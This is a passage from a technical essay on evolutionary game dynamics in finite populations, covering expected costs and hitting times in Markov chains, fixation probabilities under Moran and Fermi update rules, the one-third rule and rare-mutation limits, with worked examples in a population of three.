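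Weighting the two starting states equally is a convention, since the process does not produce them equally often. A lone cooperator appears when a mutation occurs under full defection, and a lone defector when one occurs under full cooperation. A lone cooperator leads to full cooperation with probability 4/19, while a lone defector leads to full defection with probability 10/19. In the long run, the population must switch between the two uniform states equally often in each direction, so periods that begin with a lone cooperator must be 2.5 times as common as those that begin with a lone defector. With the corresponding weights of 5/7 and 2/7, the average cost of a mixed period is exactly 10 instead of 10.8.

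The bigger difference arises because this measure leaves out the cost of full cooperation. Mixed and uniform periods alternate, and 2/7 of the uniform periods are periods of full cooperation, which last 10 steps and cost 30 on average. For every 10 that the institution spends in mixed periods, it therefore spends 60/7, or about 8.6, on full cooperation. A measure that stops at either uniform state omits this spending, which is 46% of the long-run cost.

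### Average cost and the effect of the starting point

The average cost per step needs only the stationary distribution. Write it as

A = π_0 s_0 + π_1 s_1 + ⋯ + π_N s_N

In the example, each cooperator costs 1 per step, so A equals the average number of cooperators, 13/12. The starting state does not affect A because its influence fades while the number of steps keeps growing.

It still affects the total, though. After a large number of steps n, the expected total from state i is close to nA + g_i, where g_i is a fixed amount that depends on the start. To find these amounts, look one step ahead again. The cost of n + 1 steps from i is the cost of the first step plus the cost of n steps from the next state:

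(n + 1)A + g_i = s_i + Σ_k P_ik (nA + g_k)

The nA terms cancel, and the rest is

g_i = s_i − A + Σ_k P_ik g_k

or, in matrix form, (I − P)g = s − A·1. This is the Poisson equation, and g is the relative cost. Because I − P has no inverse, the equation fixes g only up to a constant. Adding 5 to every g_i gives another solution, but the differences between starting states stay the same, and these are what we want.

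In a population of three where each cooperator costs 1, the equation for state 0 is g_0 = −13/12 + 0.9g_0 + 0.1g_1, so g_1 − g_0 = 65/6, or about 10.83. The equations for states 1 and 2 then give g_2 − g_1 = 14.17 and g_3 − g_2 = 19.17. Starting with full cooperation costs 44.17 more in the long run than starting with full defection. This difference comes from the early steps, since both populations eventually cost 13/12 per step on average.

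Relative cost also connects the average with the cost of reaching a state. A long run from i consists of the journey to a target j followed by a long run from j. Comparing their costs gives

expected cost from i to j = A × expected time from i to j + g_i − g_j

For the journey from 0 to 3, this is 80 × 13/12 − 44.17 = 42.5. Multiplying the time by the average cost without the subtraction would give 86.7, more than twice the correct value. A journey to full cooperation spends no steps in the most expensive state, so the long-run average is a poor estimate of its cost per step.

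### A fundamental matrix for a process that never stops

Kemeny and Snell's second fundamental matrix solves the Poisson equation for any set of costs. Let W = 1π be the matrix in which every row is the stationary distribution. Then define

Z = (I − P + W)⁻¹

Adding W to I − P, which has no inverse, gives a matrix that does. LibreTexts' *Mean First Passage Time for Ergodic Chains* proves this by supposing that (I − P + W)x = 0 for some column x. Multiplying by π from the left gives πx = 0, so Wx = 0 and x = Px. For a chain that can get from any state to any other, only constant columns satisfy x = Px, and the only constant column with πx = 0 is zero. So x must be zero, which means that I − P + W has an inverse.

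Since PW, WP and W² all equal W, multiplying out (I − W)(I − P + W) gives I − P. Multiplying by Z from the right then gives the property that makes Z useful:

(I − P)Z = I − W

Applied to the costs, it gives (I − P)Zs = s − A·1, so Z·s is a solution of the Poisson equation.

The entries have a meaning in terms of visits too. For the chains here,

Z = I + (P − W) + (P² − W) + (P³ − W) + ⋯

Each bracket compares the probability of being in a state after so many steps with that state's long-run share. Kemeny and Snell show that, over a long period, a population that starts in i spends about z_ij − π_j more steps in j than the long-run share alone would predict. The entries can be negative. In the population of three, 72 times Z is

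| From \ to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 425 | 3 | −118 | −238 |
| 1 | 5 | 183 | 2 | −118 |
| 2 | −295 | 3 | 242 | 122 |
| 3 | −595 | −177 | 122 | 722 |

A population that starts with full defection spends 238/72 + 1/6, or about 3.5, fewer steps in full cooperation than expected from the long-run share of that state, and one that starts with full cooperation spends about 9.9 more. Weighting the columns by the costs 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 2,233/72 for the last row and −947/72 for the first, which again differ by 44.17.

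Z also contains the expected time between every pair of states, whereas F has to be calculated afresh for each target. Let m_ij be the expected time to reach j from i, with m_jj = 0. Looking one step ahead, m_ij = 1 + Σ_k P_ik m_kj whenever i is not j. When i = j, the right-hand side is the average time to return to j, which is 1/π_j. Column j of these times therefore satisfies

(I − P)m_j = 1 − (1/π_j)e_j

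where e_j is a column with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. By the property of Z above, minus column j of Z divided by π_j satisfies the same equation. Two solutions can differ only by a constant, and m_jj = 0 fixes it:

m_ij = (z_jj − z_ij)/π_j

From 0 to 3, this is (722/72 + 238/72)/(1/6) = 80, as before. From 3 to 0, it is (425/72 + 595/72)/(5/12) = 34. With these parameters, replacing defection with cooperation takes more than twice as long as the reverse.

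We need π before we can write down Z. Kemeny later noticed that we can avoid this, as the preface to the reprint of *Finite Markov Chains* explains. We can replace π in every row of W with any row of numbers r that sums to 1, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). The inverse changes, but the formula for the times still holds, and multiplying r by the inverse gives π. *Simple procedures for finding mean first passage times in Markov chains* develops several families of matrices that avoid the need to calculate π first. This helps most in games with many strategies, where there may be no simple formula for π. With two strategies, the product formula gives π directly, and there is an even shorter way to calculate the times.

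### One state at a time

Because a birth-death chain cannot skip a state, the expected time from 0 to 3 is the sum of three shorter waits. Let U_i be the expected time to get from i to i + 1. From state i, the population may move up and finish, stay where it is, or fall to i − 1 and have to climb back to i first. Therefore

U_i = 1 + (1 − T_i⁺ − T_i⁻)U_i + T_i⁻(U_(i−1) + U_i)

which simplifies to T_i⁺U_i = 1 + T_i⁻U_(i−1). Now multiply by π_i. Detailed balance lets us replace π_i T_i⁻ with π_(i−1) T_(i−1)⁺, so

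π_i T_i⁺ U_i = π_i + π_(i−1) T_(i−1)⁺ U_(i−1)

The last term has the same form as the left-hand side, one state lower. Repeating the step down to state 0 gives

U_i = (π_0 + π_1 + ⋯ + π_i)/(π_i T_i⁺)

The numerator of the formula is the share of time that the population spends at or below i, and the denominator is how often it crosses from i to i + 1. Each spell at or below i ends with one crossing, and in the long run each begins with a fall from i + 1 to i. Dividing the share of time by the frequency of crossings therefore gives the average length of a spell that starts in i.

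If each step in state k costs s_k, replacing the 1 in the first equation with s_i gives the cost of the same climb:

cost from i to i + 1 = (π_0 s_0 + π_1 s_1 + ⋯ + π_i s_i)/(π_i T_i⁺)

For the population of three:

| Climb | Expected steps | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (5/12)/(1/24) = 10 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | (2/3)/(1/30) = 20 | (1/4)/(1/30) = 7.5 |
| 2 to 3 | (5/6)/(1/60) = 50 | (7/12)/(1/60) = 35 |

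We get the same totals, 80 and 42.5, without inverting a matrix. For downward movement, the numerator contains the states at or above the starting one and the denominator contains T_i⁻. The waits are 10, 10 and 14 steps, 34 in total.

By detailed balance, the expected times to climb from i to i + 1 and to descend from i + 1 to i have the same denominator. Their numerators together include the stationary probability of every state once, so they add up to 1. The expected time for the round trip between neighbouring states is therefore 1/(π_i T_i⁺). In the example, the three round trips take 24, 30 and 60 steps. The round trip between full defection and full cooperation takes the sum of these, 114 steps, which equals the sum of the two one-way times, 80 + 34.

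This adding up works exactly like adding the resistances of electrical resistors in a row. If a resistor of size 1/(π_i T_i⁺) joins each state to the next, the expected round-trip time between any two states equals the resistance between them. Palacios and Tetali (1996), in *A note on expected hitting times for birth and death chains*, used electric networks to find closed formulas for the expected times in finite and infinite chains. Others had found formulas by different methods. *Mean passage times for tridiagonal transition matrices* mentions a 1993 result by Krafft and Schaefer for general discrete-time chains and a 1989 result by Blom for a special chain called the Ehrenfest urn. It also adds a method that works in continuous time as well.

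There is a closed formula for the visits as well. If the process stops at state m, then for i and k below m

F_ik = π_k × Σ 1/(π_l T_l⁺)

where l runs from the larger of i and k up to m − 1. The number of steps in state 0 on the way from 0 to 3, for instance, is 5/12 × (24 + 30 + 60) = 47.5. The sum is the same if i and k trade places, so π_i F_ik = π_k F_ki. Probabilists call F the Green's function. Markowsky and Palacios (2016), in *Symmetry in the Green’s function for birth-death chains*, prove a symmetric relation for it in two ways, one through Brownian motion and the other through electric networks.

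These formulas require much less computation in large populations. According to *Estimating Hitting Times Locally At Scale* (2025), exact calculation for a random walk on a general network of n points can take time proportional to n³. For a birth-death chain, we need only keep a running total of the stationary shares and do one division per state, so the work grows in proportion to N. The electrical method also extends to chains whose states form a tree. *Birth and death chains on finite trees* (Palacios and Quiroz, 2016) gives an algorithm that finds the required resistances in linear time.

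Sometimes the whole sum simplifies. Without selection, at the mutation rate μ = 1/(2N + 1) where all states are equally likely, U_i becomes 2N²/[(1 − μ)(N − i)]. Adding these from i = 0 to N − 1 gives the expected time from no cooperators to all cooperators:

2N² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ + 1/N)/(1 − μ)

For N = 100, this is about 104,000 steps, during which each individual has about 1,040 chances to change strategy. At a cost of 1 per cooperator per step, the total cost is about 4.2 million, or about 40 per step. This is below the long-run average of 50 because a process that starts with 0 cooperators and stops on reaching N spends more of its time with few cooperators.

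### How much a single run can differ from the mean

All these times and costs are averages over many runs. Kemeny and Snell warn that the variances are often large compared with the means, which makes the mean a fairly unreliable prediction for one run. F gives the variance of the time as well. If t is the column of expected times, the variances are

(2F − I)t − t²

where t² means that we square each entry separately. From state 0 to state 3 in the example, the variance is 5,270, so the standard deviation is about 73 steps around a mean of 80.

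The distribution is also lopsided. Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla (2015), in *When the mean is not enough*, build on a theorem, which they attribute to Karlin and McGregor, that expresses such a time in a continuous-time chain as a sum of independent random waits. The corresponding sum for the example has three waits, which end with probabilities of about 0.014, 0.2 and 0.49 per step and last 73, 5 and 2 steps on average. These averages have the same total as those for the climbs from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, which are 10, 20 and 50 steps, but the waits do not correspond to the individual climbs. The longest wait accounts for most of the average total and gives the distribution a long tail. Half of all runs reach full cooperation within 58 steps, well below the mean, while about 7% take more than 200.

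Ashcroft and colleagues found broad, skewed distributions in larger populations too. They studied 100 individuals playing different games without mutation, starting with ten mutants, and looked at the runs in which the mutants took over. Their exact method needs a number of operations proportional to N³, whereas simulation can take exponentially long, either because the mutants hardly ever take over or because both strategies persist for a very long time.

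## 1993 to 2006: games enter the model and mutation is taken to be very rare

Games came into these models partly through economics. A game can have several equilibria, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and it is often unclear which one a population will reach. Two 1993 papers offered an answer. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) studied a finite population in which successful strategies expand and mutations can occur in every period. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players choose the best reply to their incomplete knowledge of past play and occasionally make a mistake. In both models, very rare mutations or mistakes can rule out most equilibria. Typically only one remains, and the population spends almost all of its time there.

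### Counting mistakes

Selection in these models is essentially deterministic. Apart from mistakes, individuals change only to the strategy that does better.

Take a game with four rounds. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Some individuals always defect. The others play tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Over the four rounds they earn:

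| | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so both uniform populations are equilibria. In a population of ten with three tit-for-tat players, tit for tat has an average payoff of 5 and defection 5.33. With four tit-for-tat players, the averages are 6 and 5.78. Tit for tat therefore has the higher average payoff once at least four individuals play it.

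Suppose that in each period everybody switches to the better strategy and then, independently, makes a mistake with a small probability ε. Ten defectors leave their equilibrium only if at least four of them make a mistake in the same period, which happens with probability about 210ε⁴. Ten tit-for-tat players leave theirs only if at least seven do, which happens with probability about 120ε⁷. (There are 210 ways to choose four individuals out of ten and 120 ways to choose seven.) In the long run the population must switch equally often in both directions, so the ratio of time spent defecting to time spent playing tit for tat is about (120/210)ε³. This ratio goes to zero as ε does, so we can find the long-run equilibrium just by counting the mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium.

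The winner is the strategy that earns more when the population is evenly split. Antal and colleagues explain that this condition came out of the 1993 analysis. In a large population, this is the risk-dominant strategy, the one that earns more against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. Here tit for tat earns 7.5 against such a partner and defection earns 6.

With ε = 0.01, ten defectors take about 500,000 periods to leave their equilibrium. Twenty defectors take about 30 million because they need six simultaneous mistakes. Antal and colleagues note that this waiting time grows exponentially with population size.

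The prediction also depends on mistakes being about equally likely in every state. If individuals in the all-defector population made mistakes with probability ε² instead of ε, the probability of leaving that state would be of order ε⁸, and the prediction would change to defection. In *On the occupation measure of evolution models with vanishing mutations*, Benaïm, Bravo and Faure (2026) cite the general result that if mutation rates may vary freely from state to state, a suitable choice of rates can produce any long-run distribution that is possible without mutation.

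Their own theorem covers people who make fewer mistakes as they gain experience. It guarantees the usual long-run shares if the mistake rate falls slowly enough. In the example with ten players, the rate in period n may fall like n^(−A) for any A below 1/8, so more than one choice in ten would still be a mistake after 100 million periods.

### Payoffs in Moran's model

In 2004, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, put games into Moran's genetic model, where selection itself is random. They made each individual's chance of reproducing proportional to its fitness, which is

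f = 1 − w + w × average payoff

where w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. At w = 0 everyone has fitness 1 and the game has no effect.

Let j be the number of individuals who play strategy A, while the others play B. Without mutation,

T_j⁺ = ((N − j)/N) × j f_A / (j f_A + (N − j) f_B)

T_j⁻ = (j/N) × (N − j) f_B / (j f_A + (N − j) f_B)

so T_j⁻/T_j⁺ = f_B/f_A. As long as both fitnesses are positive, the count can move in either direction from any mixed state. One mutant can then take over the population even if its strategy earns less at every stage.

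### The probability of taking over

The fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over when no further mutation occurs. To find it, let φ_j be the probability that A takes over from a count of j, with φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. Looking one step ahead,

φ_j = T_j⁻ φ_(j−1) + (1 − T_j⁻ − T_j⁺) φ_j + T_j⁺ φ_(j+1)

which rearranges to

φ_(j+1) − φ_j = (T_j⁻/T_j⁺) × (φ_j − φ_(j−1))

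Each increase in φ is therefore the previous increase multiplied by T_j⁻/T_j⁺. The first increase is φ_1 itself, and all N increases add up to 1. Dividing by the sum of the products gives the fixation probability of a lone A player:

ρ_A = φ_1 = 1 / (1 + Σ_k Π_j T_j⁻/T_j⁺)

Here k runs from 1 to N − 1, and j runs from 1 to k within each product. The last increase, 1 − φ_(N−1), is the probability that a lone B player takes over, so ρ_B equals ρ_A times the product of all N − 1 ratios.

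The derivation holds for any birth-death chain with absorbing ends. In the population of three (b = 2, c = 1, a bonus of 1 and β = ln 2), copying without mutation makes the ratio 2 in both mixed states. The three increases in φ are in the proportion 1 : 2 : 4, so a lone cooperator takes over with probability φ_1 = 1/7 and a lone defector with probability 1 − φ_2 = 1 − 3/7 = 4/7. Without the bonus, the ratio is 4 and these probabilities become 1/21 and 16/21.

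When the payoff difference is the same in every state, the sum is an ordinary geometric series. With r = exp(−βΔ), Traulsen and colleagues obtain

φ_j = (r^j − 1)/(r^N − 1)

For r = 2, a lone cooperator's chance falls from 1/7 among three individuals to about one in a million among twenty.

Without selection, every ratio is 1 and a mutant takes over with probability 1/N. Nowak and colleagues use 1/N as a benchmark and say that selection favours A replacing B if ρ_A is above it. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) distinguish this from whether a single A player initially has the higher fitness. Applying both criteria to both strategies gives eight possible patterns of selection in a finite population, compared with three in an infinite one.

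The pattern can change with population size alone. In one of their examples, A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. A always wins in an infinite population because it earns more against either partner. Yet in populations of up to 21, selection favours B replacing A and opposes the reverse, because A players are much more rewarding partners than B players and each B player has one more A player to meet than each A player does. Selection favours A replacing B only in populations of 51 or more.

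### The one-third rule

When selection is weak, there is a simple test for whether ρ_A exceeds 1/N. Write β for the strength of selection in either model. Each ratio T_j⁻/T_j⁺ is then close to 1 − βΔ_j, and a product of such ratios is close to 1 minus β times the sum of the payoff differences in it. The difference Δ_j appears in N − j of the products, so

1/ρ_A ≈ N − β × [(N − 1)Δ_1 + (N − 2)Δ_2 + ⋯ + Δ_(N−1)]

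A mutant does better than the benchmark if the bracket is positive. Payoffs when A is rare have the largest weights because most changes in the count happen then. Without selection, the expected number of changes from a count of j before one strategy takes over is proportional to N − j.

In a two-player game, Δ_j is linear in j, so its weighted average equals its value at the weighted average of j. With weights N − j, that average is (N + 1)/3. Weak selection therefore favours A replacing B exactly when A would earn more than B in a population with (N + 1)/3 A players, which is about one third of a large population. This condition is equivalent to the inequality in the four payoffs that Nowak and colleagues derived.

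In the four-round game, tit for tat starts to pay better than defection when (N + 8)/5 individuals play it. For N = 10 this threshold is 3.6, just below (N + 1)/3 = 3.67, so selection favours tit for tat replacing defection. For N = 9, selection does not favour this replacement. With ten rounds, a population of four is large enough, and with three rounds, no population is large enough.

The rule applies only to weak selection. At a fixed w, a very large population makes it hard for the first few tit-for-tat players to survive. Nowak and colleagues find that an intermediate population size is often best for starting cooperation.

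Mistake counting also compares payoffs at a single population share, but at one half instead of one third, because it compares the two strategies with each other and not with a neutral mutant. Suppose that, in a large population under weak selection, A earns more than B once A's share exceeds 40%. Traulsen and Hauert show that a lone A player then has a better chance of taking over than a lone B player, even though both chances are below 1/N.

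### Three update rules

Linear fitness has an awkward limit. If payoffs can be negative, a large enough w makes fitness negative too, and a probability cannot be proportional to a negative number. One solution is to keep Moran's births and deaths but set fitness to exp(β × payoff), which is always positive. Then

T_j⁺/T_j⁻ = f_A/f_B = exp(βΔ_j)

Another is to use the Fermi rule. Traulsen and co-authors developed it for games in finite populations in 2006 and 2007, crediting earlier work by Blume (1993) and by Szabó and Tőke (1998). Without mutation, the chance of drawing one individual of each strategy is the same for both directions and cancels, leaving

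T_j⁺/T_j⁻ = (1 + exp(βΔ_j))/(1 + exp(−βΔ_j)) = exp(βΔ_j)

The exponential Moran process and the Fermi rule therefore give identical fixation probabilities for any game and any β. They differ in speed. For the population of three with the bonus:

| Rule | T_1⁺ | T_1⁻ | T_2⁺ | T_2⁻ | ρ_C | ρ_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran, linear fitness, w = 1/2 | 2/15 | 4/15 | 4/21 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Moran, exponential fitness, β = ln 2 | 2/15 | 4/15 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 4/7 |
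| Fermi, β = ln 2 | 2/27 | 4/27 | 2/27 | 4/27 | 1/7 | 4/7 |

Under linear fitness, payoff levels matter as well as differences. Cooperators earn one unit less than defectors in both mixed states, but everyone earns more when there are two cooperators, so the one-unit gap is smaller relative to their fitness. Adding one unit to all three individuals' payoffs would raise a lone cooperator's chance of taking over from 1/6 to 2/9 under linear fitness, but would not change it under the two exponential rules.

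This affects the comparison between rewards and punishments. If the institution fines each defector 1 instead of paying each cooperator 1, the payoff difference is still −1, so the exponential rules give the same fixation probabilities. But under linear fitness with w = 1/2, a lone cooperator now has a payoff of −1 and a fitness of 0, so it never reproduces.

When selection is weak, the ratio for each of the three rules is close to 1 − βΔ_j (or 1 − wΔ_j), so the one-third rule holds for all of them.

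### From one mutant to the long run

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, showed how to calculate the long-run distribution when mutation is very rare from fixation probabilities, which describe the fate of a single mutant. Their theorem requires that, without mutation, every uniform population is absorbing and the chain always ends in one of them. With mutation, a single Y player appears in a population of X players with a probability close to μ × m_XY, where m_XY is a fixed number, and two mutants appear together far less often.

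We can construct a small chain with only the uniform populations as its states. It moves from "all play X" to "all play Y" with probability m_XY × ρ_XY, where ρ_XY is the probability that a lone Y player takes over a population of X players. (Taylor and colleagues write the two letters in the opposite order.) If the small chain has exactly one stationary distribution, the stationary distribution of the full chain tends to it as μ goes to 0.

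The proof uses only the steps of the full chain at which the population is uniform. Leaving out the other steps has little effect, because the share of time with mixed populations goes to zero as μ does. From "all play X", the next uniform state is nearly always "all play X" again, because no mutation has occurred or the mutant has died out. The next uniform state is "all play Y" with a probability close to μ × m_XY × ρ_XY, since the chance of a second mutation during the takeover becomes negligible. All these switching probabilities share the factor μ, so it affects how often the population switches but not the share of time it spends in each uniform state.

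With two strategies and equal mutation rates, the share of time spent in full cooperation tends to

ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D)

In the example, this is (1/7)/(1/7 + 4/7) = 1/5. The product formula for π gives the same answer. Both T_0⁺ and T_3⁻ equal μ, so they cancel in π_3/π_0, and the product of the remaining ratios tends to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The population spends a quarter as much time in full cooperation as in full defection, and almost none in the mixed states. *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) derives the result for Moran's model both ways.

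When μ is 0.001, for example, a population takes about 7,000 steps on average to go from full defection to full cooperation, and about 1,750 to go back. Without the bonus, the ratio of cooperation's long-run share to defection's would be 1/16, so in this limit the bonus raises cooperation's share from 1/17 to 1/5. How small μ must be for these figures to be accurate depends on the game and the population size.

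### The contrast with mistake counting

Mistake counting gives a different answer for the same three individuals. If everyone always switches to the better strategy, one mistake ends full cooperation, because the lone defector earns more and the others copy it. Full defection ends only if all three make a mistake at once. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent in full cooperation therefore goes to zero. With random copying, a single mutation can end either uniform state, and the share of time spent in full cooperation remains one fifth however small μ becomes.

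For the same reason, the relative frequency of the two kinds of mutation matters in Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem. If defectors tried cooperating four times as often as cooperators tried defecting, the population would spend half its time cooperating and half defecting. In mistake counting, a constant factor like this makes no difference in the limit, because it cannot offset extra powers of ε.

The theorem also does not cover the coordination games of the 1993 papers. If selection is deterministic and both uniform states withstand one mutant, every fixation probability is zero, so the small chain never leaves its starting state and every distribution over its states is stationary.

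The two approaches become more similar as β grows. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) describes the extreme case, in which nobody ever copies a strategy with a lower payoff, and calls the resulting process random in time but deterministic in direction. In the population of three, the limiting share of cooperation is 1/(1 + exp(2β)), which also goes to zero as β increases.

### Which equilibrium wins under random selection

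Random selection need not favour the equilibrium that mistake counting selects, even in large populations. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues give an example with fitness equal to payoff:

| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 24 |

B is risk-dominant: against an evenly split population it earns an average of 12.5, compared with 12 for A. A population of B players also earns more than a population of A players. Yet when mutation is rare, a large population spends nearly all its time playing A. With 100 individuals and equal mutation rates, it plays B about one ten-millionth of the time.

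This happens because reproduction depends on the ratio of the two payoffs. Among A players, a rare B player earns about 1 while the others earn about 16, a sixteenfold disadvantage. Among B players, a rare A player earns 8 while the others earn 24, only a threefold disadvantage. A can therefore invade B much more easily than B can invade A.

Under the Fermi rule, differences count instead, and the disadvantages are about 15 and 16. The ratio of the fixation probabilities is then

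ρ_A/ρ_B = exp(β × (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + ⋯ + Δ_(N−1)))

The sum is −42 for 100 individuals, so with β = 0.1 the population plays A only about 1.5% of the time. Traulsen and Hauert show that, under this rule, the risk-dominant strategy has the higher fixation probability in large populations at any strength of selection. Predicting which equilibrium a population will reach therefore requires knowing how people respond to payoffs as well as which strategy has the higher payoff.

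### More than two strategies

The theorem saves the most work when there are many strategies. With 100 individuals and ten strategies, the full chain has more than four trillion states. The small chain has ten, and its transition probabilities require only 90 fixation probabilities, each calculated from a contest between two strategies.

Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies, each of which is the best reply to itself. With ten individuals and equal mutation rates, the population spends 72%, 6% and 22% of the time at the first, second and third strategies. With 50 individuals, it spends 92% of the time at the third. If players of the second strategy are made 100 times less likely to mutate, that strategy's share rises from 6% to 87% with ten individuals, because the population rarely leaves it. With 50, its share is only 0.4%, because payoff differences have a much larger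 effect on the fixation probabilities.

Takeovers involve only two strategies at a time, so the dynamics of a population with three strategies have no effect on the limit. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues illustrate this with languages. Speakers of language 1 understand each other best but hardly understand anyone else, while speakers of languages 2 and 3 communicate well with each other. In an infinite population that starts with all three languages, language 2 wins from the largest share of starting points, 35%. In a large finite population with rare mutation, language 1 prevails because its speakers do so well among themselves that a newcomer with another language rarely takes over.

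In *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) first let the mutation rate go to zero and then let the population grow. The order matters because, if the population grows first, its members need not all play the same strategy most of the time. In the snowdrift game, where each strategy does better when it is rare, a large population with a small fixed mutation rate can stay near a mixture of the two strategies.

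The original theorem also requires that, with mutation, the full chain can get from every state to every other. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on “Imitation processes with small mutations”*, gave another proof that replaces this condition with a weaker one, that the full chain has a unique stationary distribution. This helps when it matters who plays which strategy. For example, if individuals stand in a circle and copy only their neighbours, and mutants appear only in uniform populations, the mutant's strategy always occupies one unbroken stretch of the circle. The population therefore never returns to an arrangement in which the two strategies alternate. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) also uses a model in which mutants appear only in uniform populations, and notes that it has a unique stationary distribution because all its long-run behaviour takes place within a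 single set of states.

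## 2006 to 2017: how the strength of selection changes expected times

Fixation probabilities show how often a mutant's strategy takes over, but not how long that takes. Whether stronger selection speeds up the process depends on the game, on whether mutation continues, and on which of several times we measure.

### Timing a takeover

Suppose a single mutant appears in a uniform population and no further mutation occurs. The unconditional fixation time is the average number of steps until the population is uniform again, whichever strategy wins. The conditional fixation time is the same average taken only over runs in which the mutant's strategy takes over.

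Unconditional and conditional times can differ greatly. For β = 0, *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* gives an unconditional time of 2N × (1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/(N − 1)) steps and a conditional time of 2N(N − 1). With 100 individuals, these are about 1,035 and 19,800 steps. The unconditional average is lower because it includes the 99% of mutants that die out, usually soon.

In the earlier population of three (b = 2, c = 1, a bonus of 1 and β = ln 2), but without mutation, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 1/7. The population becomes uniform again after an average of 54/7 steps (about 7.7), but the runs in which the cooperator takes over last an average of 81/7 steps (about 11.6).

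A lone defector succeeds four times as often, but its successful takeovers also take 11.6 steps on average. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* (2006), Antal and Scheuring proved that the two conditional times are equal for any game and any population size, as long as the count can rise or fall from every mixed state.

The proof starts with any run in which a lone cooperator takes over, so that the number of cooperators goes from 1 to N. Dropping the last step, reversing the rest so that it leads from N − 1 to 1, and adding a final step to 0 gives a run of the same length in which a lone defector takes over. The reversal multiplies the probability of every such run by the same factor, the product of T_j⁻/T_j⁺ over all mixed states. In the example this factor is 2 × 2 = 4, so the defector succeeds four times as often. Because the factor is the same for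 short and long runs, the whole distribution of takeover times is the same for both types, not just the average.

This is consistent with the earlier result that, with μ = 0.1, it takes 80 steps to get from full defection to full cooperation and 34 steps to get back. Those times include the wait for a mutant and all the failed attempts.

Here, the bonus makes a lone cooperator three times as likely to take over, up from a probability of 1/21. It also makes successful takeovers slightly slower, at 11.6 steps instead of 10.7.

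### How the game changes the times

In a population of three, we can compare the main types of game exactly. Under the Fermi rule without mutation, each stay in a mixed state lasts 4.5 steps on average. The conditional time is 9/(1 − h), where h is the probability that the next change from state 1 is upwards times the probability that the next change from state 2 is downwards. The takeover lasts longer when the count moves back and forth between the two mixed states more often.

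The table follows a lone mutant whose strategy earns one unit more or less than the other, depending on the game:

| Mutant strategy's payoff difference with one mutant, with two | Unconditional: β = 0 | β = ln 2 | Very large β | Conditional: β = 0 | β = ln 2 | Very large β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 (mutant dominates) | 9 | 9.6 | 9 | 12 | 11.6 | 9 |
| −1, −1 (cooperator with the bonus) | 9 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 12 | 11.6 | 9 |
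| +1, −1 (coexistence) | 9 | 13.5 | unbounded | 12 | 16.2 | unbounded |
| −1, +1 (coordination) | 9 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 12 | 10.1 | 9 |

In a coexistence game, such as the snowdrift game, each strategy earns more when it is rare. Selection therefore keeps pulling the population back to a mixture, and stronger selection makes both expected times longer. In a coordination game, each strategy earns more when it is common. Lone mutants usually disappear quickly, and the few that take over do so quickly.

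For larger populations, write the mutants' payoff difference as Δ_i = ui + v when there are i of them. Here u is the amount by which the difference changes with each additional mutant. For weak selection under the Fermi rule, *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* derives

unconditional time ≈ 2N H + vN(N − 1 − H)β

conditional time ≈ 2N(N − 1) − uN(N − 1)(N² + N − 6)β/18

where H = 1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/(N − 1). To first order in β, the unconditional time depends only on v and the conditional time only on u. In the donation game the payoff difference is the same in every state, so u = 0 and a small increase in β from zero hardly changes the length of a successful takeover. A constant bonus does not alter this. If the bonus shrank as cooperators became more common, u would be negative and successful takeovers would take longer.

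The same paper compares these approximations with exact results and with averages over ten million simulated runs in populations of 100. The unconditional and conditional times both rose with β in the coexistence game and fell in the coordination game. The paper's example of a dominant mutant had an advantage that grew as it spread, which makes u positive. In that example, the unconditional time rose with β because fewer mutants died out early, while the conditional time fell. The approximations work only up to a β of about 1/N. In the coexistence game, the exact times rise faster than the linear approximation even under weak selection.

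Antal and Scheuring worked out what happens in large populations at a fixed strength of selection, using Moran's model with fitness proportional to payoff:

| Game | Conditional fixation time as N grows |
|---|---|
| No payoff differences | N(N − 1) |
| One strategy dominates | proportional to N ln N |
| Coordination | proportional to N ln N |
| Coexistence | grows exponentially |

The N ln N comes from the start and end of the mutants' spread, when one of the two strategies is rare. When only j individuals play a strategy, their number takes on the order of N/j steps to change, and adding N/1, N/2, N/3 and so on gives roughly N ln N. In a coordination game, the mutants must also get through a range of states where selection acts against them. Only an exponentially small share succeed, but they pass through quickly, because mutants that stay in those states for long are driven back.

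Coexistence games show why fixation probabilities should be reported with expected times. A lone mutant's chance of taking over can stay well above zero as N grows, because the mutants establish themselves easily and one strategy must eventually win. But unless the population is small, the takeover would usually take too long for anyone to observe. Antal and Scheuring found coexistence games in which one strategy was only slightly worse than the other when common, and selection made takeovers faster until N became large enough.

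### Why an advantageous mutant can take longer

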